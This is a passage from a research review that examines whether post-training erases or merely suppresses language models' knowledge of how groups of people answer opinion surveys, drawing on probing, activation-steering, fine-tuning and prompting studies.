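Judgments of who wrote the chat messages got worse because the features that mark AI-written news indicate the wrong author in chats. Probes for authorship stayed about as accurate as before. A small set of examples can therefore change a model's answer without removing the information behind it. But the control training did not reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

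#### How far this carries over to opinions

Opinion questions, unlike these judgments, have no right answer, so a model can only be right about the share of people who give each answer. The d′ score does not measure whether a model's probabilities match those shares. For example, a model that gave every human-written text a 98% chance of being AI-written and every AI-written text a 99% chance would get a perfect score.

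Another difference matters more for the question of lost knowledge. The evidence of authorship is in the prompt, whereas a survey prompt contains only the word "Democrats" and a question, so the model has to recall what Democrats think from its weights. Post-training could leave the representation of those words intact and still damage what the model recalls about them.

Laubrock's statements on diverse facts are closer to this case because they require recall. In most models, post-training changed the accuracy of probes on these facts only slightly. In OLMo 3 Think, probe accuracy fell from 1.89 to 1.64 and answer accuracy from 1.61 to 1.34, which looks more like a modest loss of accessible information than a faulty readout.

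In one of Laubrock's tests, the prompt gave the share of AI texts in the study as either 20% or 80%. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would raise the log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93.

Suppose a judge is told that 80% of the texts are by AI and sees a text that contains no clues. An ideal judge would give "AI" a probability of 80%. If the shift is symmetrical around even odds, these figures imply that the base models would give it 52% to 67% and the five post-trained models 86% to 99.6%. This resembles the coin experiments, in which assistants followed the direction of a stated probability but greatly exaggerated it. The post-trained models' log odds were more extreme in general, so the effect is not specific to stated shares.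 The mechanism is unclear, but Du rules out one candidate explanation for the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models, a set of "entropy neurons" that regulate how spread out a model's output is.

### Identities that converge in the upper layers

*Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) seems to show social identities disappearing inside language models. The researchers had four models answer the World Values Survey as people with different backgrounds. For one randomly chosen question, they recorded the internal states at the last position for 500 simulated people. The states were close together in the lower layers, spread out in the middle layers and drew together again in the upper layers. The researchers call this "diversity collapse" and conclude that the identities become increasingly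 hard to distinguish.

The study tested four instruction-tuned models and no base models, so it cannot show that post-training causes the convergence. A base model might show the same pattern. We would also expect some convergence near the output, where the state at the last position mainly has to determine the next token. If most of the 500 people give the same answer, the model's states for them should end up similar even if earlier layers distinguished them well. The convergence could therefore be a result of narrow answers as much as a cause.

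States can also move closer together without becoming indistinguishable. Probes stayed accurate up to the last layer in the models that Jahanparast and colleagues tested.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose says more about what an assistant retains. For each attribute, such as low income, they averaged the model's states while it answered questions under several low-income descriptions, then subtracted the average over all income levels. During the survey, they added the result to the model's states:

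h′ = h + d + ε,

where h is the original state, d is the vector for the attribute and ε is random noise that makes people with the same attributes differ. They also added vectors trained on text in five languages.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's answers was 1.22 with persona prompts and 0.48 with the full method. Removing the attribute vectors from the full method raised the divergence to 0.97, and removing only the noise raised it to 0.72. The attribute vectors come from the model's own states, so an assistant apparently contains information about identity that a persona prompt does not fully bring into its answers.

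It is harder to tell how much of that information concerns opinions. The method made the answers almost exactly as spread out as people's, which alone would lower this divergence. The researchers also chose the layer for each attribute by how closely the results matched human answers, and when they assigned layers at random, the divergence rose to 1.05 and 1.41. Some of the success therefore comes from using survey data to choose the layers, and comparing the method with a flat guess would help show how much is left.

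### The assistant axis

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggested that a post-trained model's answers for every group pass through its assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in the activations of three post-trained models that tracks how strongly a model is in that character.

They prompted the models to play 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each. Another model removed replies that did not play the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and defined the axis as

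v = (average for the default assistant) − (average over all roles).

Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so the formula alone does not show that the axis matters. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives better evidence. The main direction of variation among the roles ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant near the consultants' end. This direction was similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model (1 would mean identical).

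Adding multiples of v to a model's activations changes its behavior. Qwen 3 32B, told to be an economist and asked where it came from, normally said Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers moved its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Moving models' activations still further often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Moving them towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful replies to prompts that use a role to get around safeguards.

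Lu and colleagues also added the axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which then more often continued a text as a therapist, consultant or other helpful person. They infer that the assistant character grew largely out of human characters the base model could already play, and that post-training ties a model to the assistant character only loosely.

Lu and colleagues' results favour suppressed expression, since the models can still play other characters. But the ability to play a conservative doesn't show that a model has retained knowledge of what share of conservatives support a policy. Lu and colleagues tested role-playing, harmful replies and general abilities, not survey answers.

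In a fairly simple survey test, researchers could have an assistant answer as members of different groups while moving it in small steps away from the assistant end of the axis. They would need to compare the results with equally large moves in random directions, because any disturbance can make answers more varied. If moving along the axis brought the differences between groups closer to their real size, and did so better than a higher temperature that produced the same spread of answers, the assistant character would be part of the problem. If it only spread the answers out, narrower output would be enough to explain the results.

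### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains the same probe for opinion shares on a base model and on each stage of its own post-training. Robbani's comparison of checkpoints comes closest, but it followed training that makes models imitate people. Olmo 3's public checkpoints, which Karouzos and colleagues and Laubrock have both used, would make such a study possible.

Every checkpoint should receive the same prompts, each naming a group and asking a poll question, without any chat formatting that a base model has not learned. Researchers would then measure accuracy on questions from polls not used to train the probes. They would test a new probe trained on that checkpoint, the base model's probe applied unchanged, and the checkpoint's own answers, both uncorrected and corrected for overconfidence and preferences for certain answer letters.

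| Fresh probe | Base model's probe | Model's answers | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as before | As accurate as before | Worse | Suppressed expression or faulty readout |
| As accurate as before | Worse | Worse | Knowledge kept in a different form |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Knowledge lost, at least where the probe looks |

Prompts could distinguish between the two readings of the top row, because a suitable prompt should bring out a suppressed distribution. The bottom row would require probes at other positions, because Laubrock found that information declined at the answer position but survived at the positions of the text. If even the base model's fresh probe did no better than the average answers of the whole public, there would be little evidence that the base model had any group knowledge for post-training to remove.

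The probes also need to rank groups correctly on each question. Robbani's probes failed to do this, even though they came closer to people's answers than the model did.

The experiment would not need to be very large. The two-option polls that Jahanparast and colleagues used would leave about 120 questions for testing. If the change in a probe's error between two checkpoints had a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.009. The experiment could then detect a rise of 0.02 in the error, much less than the increases of 0.12 to 0.20 that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured in simulated answers after post-training.

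## What one-sided training damages and how much can be restored

Researchers can also find out what post-training destroys by deliberately damaging a model and then trying to repair it. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of everyday disagreements, tracked what the models lost, and then restored most of it with a different kind of training.

### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues took their questions from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions from Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing societies, such as collectivism versus individualism, and each action expresses one pole of its dimension. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each pole, for a total of 12 runs per model. Each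 run made three passes over only 219 to 254 questions. For testing, they held back all questions about work and family and a third of the rest.

They measured three things as training went on:

- The default is the action the model chooses when the prompt names no pole.
- For steerability, the prompt describes a pole and orders the model to answer accordingly. A question counts as steerable only if the model obeys for both poles.
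- For recognition, the prompt describes a pole and asks which action fits it better. The model has to be right for both poles.

Supervised fine-tuning changed all three. In Llama 3.1, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 50% to 100%. The starting figure is 50% because some runs trained toward one pole and others toward the opposite one. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and recognition fell from 76% to 11%. Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 of roughly 1,400 updates. The results for work and family were almost the same as for other topics, so training had shifted the models toward the pole itself and not just toward the actions they had trained on.

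Training can narrow a model's default answers without causing the other losses. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly all its default answers moved to the trained side at every penalty strength they tried. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty, but both fell below 25% with the weakest. The default answers alone could not have distinguished these two models. The model trained with the strongest penalty is a clear case of suppressed expression, since an instruction could still override its default.

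The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. In some runs, they reversed the preferred action on a random 25% of the training questions to imitate disagreement among annotators. The reward model still scored the majority's preferred action higher in almost every case. Under the strongest pressure, the default reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). Even with 45% of the labels reversed, it reached 70%.

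Some of the damage in these runs had little to do with the opposing view. The reweighting formula predicts the least change where the reward has the least weight, and at settings that gave it little weight, the default did mostly stay where it started. But at one of these settings (β = 10), the combined probability of the two answer letters fell from over 90% to 13%, and a judge model rejected 31% of the free-text replies as malformed. The training objective compares the two answers only with each other, so it doesn't stop their combined probability from falling. In free text, the models with weak rewards were even harder to steer than those with strong ones. Long training on a few hundred questions can apparently make a model worse at following instructions without changing its opinions much.

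### Whether the models can't or won't

The recognition test separates "can't" failures from "won't" failures. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognize the right answer, so these count as "can't" failures. On a smaller set, they recognized the right answer but still didn't give it. Refusal therefore seems to explain only a small part of the lost steerability.

In the remaining cases, the models may still be able to tell which action fits which pole, even though they fail the recognition test. Passing requires two correct answers, so a model that guessed at random would pass on 25% of questions, and one that chose the same action whatever the prompt asked would pass on none. Llama's 11% is closer to the second result. When steering failed, the models chose the trained action under both instructions, and the same tendency could make them fail the recognition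 test.

The models' free-text answers suggest that they could often still argue for the opposing view. A judge model rated replies from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested pole and 4 is balanced. When told to argue for the pole opposed by training, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 at the end. When the same trained models had to pick an option, they could be steered on under 1% of questions. A multiple-choice test therefore exaggerates how much the models had lost, because they still expressed the opposing view in writing, though more weakly.

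### Bringing recognition back

The researchers then trained the damaged Llama models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability were above 90% on new questions. They repeated the experiment on Pew Research Center polls, replacing the poles with the majority positions of two groups that disagree. One pair was very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, and the other was atheists and Protestants. The table gives the results at the end of each stage.

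| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday decisions: default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Everyday decisions: recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Everyday decisions: steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Political polls: default on the trained side | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Political polls: recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Political polls: steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
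| Religious polls: recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| Religious polls: steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

On everyday decisions, the models regained access to the opposing pole and mostly kept their trained default, though in one of the 12 runs the default fell to 35%. The models also became steerable again in free text, where the average score for both poles rose from 5.85 to 6.63, above the 6.28 the model started with. In one run, however, only 21% of the free-text replies were usable.

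Dierking and colleagues do not claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The recognition training contained no steering prompts, but the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other.

The political polls give a further reason for caution. Before any one-sided training, the model could answer as both groups on 46% of the questions but recognized both groups' answers on only 13%. On at least a third of the questions, then, it could do what the recognition test suggests it couldn't. One-sided training then raised recognition while lowering steerability. The recognition test must partly measure how well a model copes with that type of prompt. (The religious polls show a similar pattern, but with only 50 test questions.)

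The polls are still a more direct test of what a model knows about the public, because to answer for very conservative Republicans, it has to know what they think. In the everyday decisions, the prompt describes the pole, so the model only has to apply the principle it is given. But the polls test only which side each group's majority takes, on questions where that majority is above 65%, so a model could pass without knowing whether the share is 66% or 95%.

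These results also do not show how much an ordinary assistant has lost. Developers train assistants for many purposes on varied data, including many examples of following instructions. Dierking and colleagues trained on a single kind of disagreement, always in the same format and usually with every label pointing the same way. They chose this setup to isolate the effect of one-sided pressure and say it is not meant to represent deployed models.

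### What quick relearning proves

A fast recovery suggests that the ability survived training, because relearning it from scratch should take longer. However, models also learn some new abilities quickly, which weakens this argument.

To rule this out, researchers need to give the same training to a model that starts from the same low score but never had the ability. If both models improve equally fast, the recovery is no evidence of retained knowledge. Dierking and colleagues ran no such control. Their political polls come closest, because the original model scored only 13% on recognition but the final score was 64%. A model can therefore score well after recognition training without having scored well before the damage. But this model is a poor substitute for one that never knew anything about the groups, since it could already answer for both groups on nearly half the questions.

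A better control for opinions would be to hide the group's name. Researchers could train one copy of an assistant on poll results labelled "Buddhists" and another on the same results labelled with an invented name. Both copies could infer from the training data what kind of group it was, but only the first could also draw on what it had learned about Buddhists in pretraining. If the real name led to better predictions on new questions, the difference would measure retained knowledge. Repeating the test on the matching base model would show how much of that knowledge post-training had removed.

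### Training on survey results

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but one study tested models on groups that were missing from their training data. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset that pairs more than 3,000 Pew questions with the answer shares of 22 US groups. They trained models with LoRA until the probabilities of the option letters came close to those shares. They then tested the models on OpinionQA, which draws on other Pew polls, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

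Most of the models were base models, but the chat version of Llama-2-7B received the same training. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers. The last row is the distance between the real respondents and random resamples of them, which is about the lowest a model could be expected to reach.

| | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
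|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Flat guess | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Before training, the chat model did far worse than both its base model and a flat guess because it put most of its probability on a single letter. After training, it nearly matched the base model on OpinionQA, so a modest amount of survey data could repair the damage from post-training on questions from the same pollster. On the General Social Survey, it closed only 34% of the gap between a flat guess and the resampled respondents, compared with 50% for the base model. The chat model may have lost something that helps with unfamiliar surveys, but the difference could also be an accident of a single training run.

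The chat model could have caught up without having kept its knowledge, because both models might have learned what they needed from the polls. LoRA added about 4.2 million weights to a model of this size, roughly 15 times the number of answer shares in the training data, which left ample room to store new information. The same uncertainty applies to Spectrum Tuning, which also worked about as well when it started from post-trained weights as from base weights.

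For 23 groups absent from the training data, training closed an average of 43% of the gap between the base model's original error and the error from resampling respondents, nearly as much as for the groups it had trained on (47%). Much of this improvement could come from learning how Americans in general answer polls. But Suh and colleagues also checked whether predictions for one group fitted that group better than others. Before training, naming a different group did not change the predictions in a sensible way. Afterwards, the predictions differed between age groups in much the way people's answers do, although no training group was defined by age. The polls could hardly have taught the model how the young differ from the old, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining. Training on other groups taught it to use that information when a prompt names an age.

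This is good evidence that survey training can reveal knowledge a model already had, but it concerns a base model, which wasn't using that knowledge even before any post-training. This fits the finding that tuning only the unembedding also improves a base model's answers.

Other results suggest that training on the polls also taught the models something new. A random quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement, but the error kept falling as the researchers added more. If the training had only corrected how the models express what they know, we would expect the gains to level off sooner. Training also shrank Llama-3-70B's lead over Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA from 0.035 to 0.012, which could mean that the polls supplied some of what the smaller model lacked. However, correcting a flaw that was worse in the smaller model would also narrow the gap, and Suh and colleagues did not search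 for the best training settings for the larger model.

### Setting the shares during training

Developers could also try to prevent the narrowing in the first place. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to reinforcement learning, which grows as the mix of viewpoints in a model's answers departs from a target. If p(s) is the share of answers that express viewpoint s after ordinary training and q(s) is the target share, the ideal result is proportional to

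p(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, with a = β / (β + η),

where β again multiplies the reward and 1/η is the weight of the new penalty. Suppose ordinary training would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50. With a = 0.5, the result is about 91/9. As a approaches 1, it approaches the target.

Two trial runs rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target for another dimension. The rewarded default rose to 97% and 91%. Answers on the other dimension moved closer to the target, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. But the trial version applied the target to all relevant questions together, so a model could meet it by answering every question one-sidedly and varying the side between questions. That may be fine for an assistant, but it wouldn't reproduce how people divide on any particular question. The method also doesn't depend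 on what the model knows about the public, because the developer chooses the target shares.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Survey data can be used to correct a model's estimates without changing the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression that converts each share a model gives into a corrected one. If a model gives an option 60% and the real figure is 25%, that pair becomes one training example. The regression doesn't take the question or the group as input. The researchers then used it to correct the shares for new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

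The correction raised the match with people's answers by an average of 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, and one to ten known distributions could be enough to fit it. It made the match worse for some groups. These are the averages for five of the strongest models across three surveys:

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers, no group named | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Simulated answers, group named | 64.0 | 84.7 |
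| Stated estimates, no group named | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| Stated estimates, group named | 81.1 | 86.2 |

The accuracy that remains after correction may not always come from the model, even though the regression has no information about individual questions. On the World Values Survey without a named group, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3 after correction, although their original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression had learned to return the same number for every option, which after rescaling predicts equal shares for every option. In those cases, the correction would have discarded all the information in the model's answers and still improved the score.

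Naming the group also added only 0.1 points to the corrected simulated answers and 1.1 to the corrected stated estimates, so little of the improvement can reflect knowledge of particular groups. Each survey contributed only 14 to 40 questions, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing, so the test sets were tiny. This kind of correction is an easy way to fix overconfident answers, but its success is very weak evidence of what a model has retained.

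### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt that contains no survey data can't teach a model how people answer, so any accurate detail it brings out must already have been in the model. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes such a prompt, in which the user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. The paper argues that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers similar to what the model learned in pretraining.

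The method rests on an account of why models narrow. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar, so annotators may reward typical answers even when others are just as good. The paper writes the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x),

leaving out a noise term. Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. The base model's probability stands in for how typical the answer is. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula gives an ideal solution proportional to

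π_base(y | x)^γ · exp(β r_true(x, y)), with γ = 1 + αβ.

When several answers are equally good, the only effect is to raise the base model's probabilities to the power γ, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. With γ = 3, a 55/45 split becomes 65/35, and a 90/10 split becomes 99.9/0.1.

To check for the bias, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct. Annotators tended to rate the response with the higher base-model probability as more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. The effect is evident, but typicality may not fully explain it, because text with a high base-model probability is often also clearer, and readers can reasonably prefer clear writing. The estimates use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they don't show how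 large γ is in practice. A bias in preference data also can't explain why Olmo 3 had already lost variety during supervised fine-tuning.

#### How much variety returns

The prompt certainly makes answers more varied. The table gives average diversity scores across the models tested, where 100 is the maximum.

| | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
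| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

In one comparison, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and larger models benefited more than smaller ones. But between 59% and 89% of the improvement in the table comes from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Much of the effect may occur because the model can adjust each answer to the ones before it, as with coin flips.

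More varied answers also may not appear in the right proportions. Users can increase the variety further by requesting only answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.001. If the amount of variety depends on a number in the prompt, it can't show how varied the base model's answers were, let alone how opinions are distributed among people.

#### What this means for surveys

A more relevant test compared models' charity donations with those of real people. The models played participants in conversations where one person tries to persuade another to donate. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to the real one, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on 739 of the real conversations. Since the prompt contained no donation data, GPT-4.1 must have contained some information about how people vary. However, some of the spread came from the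 software, which picked one of several candidate replies at random at each turn.

In a multiple-choice survey, the prompt already lists the options, so verbalized sampling, which asks for options with their probabilities, is the same as asking the model to state an estimate. The best survey evidence for the method is therefore the comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues, in which the larger post-trained Olmo 3 came closer to people's answers by stating percentages than either it or its base model did by simulation. A stated estimate can be more accurate than anything the base model produces by answering, so asking for a distribution can do more than restore the base model's spread of answers, as the theory behind verbalized sampling would suggest it does.

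Prompts that still ask for one answer at a time have been much less successful, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Prompting can mostly recover such a model's description of how people's opinions are divided, and much less its ability to answer in those proportions.
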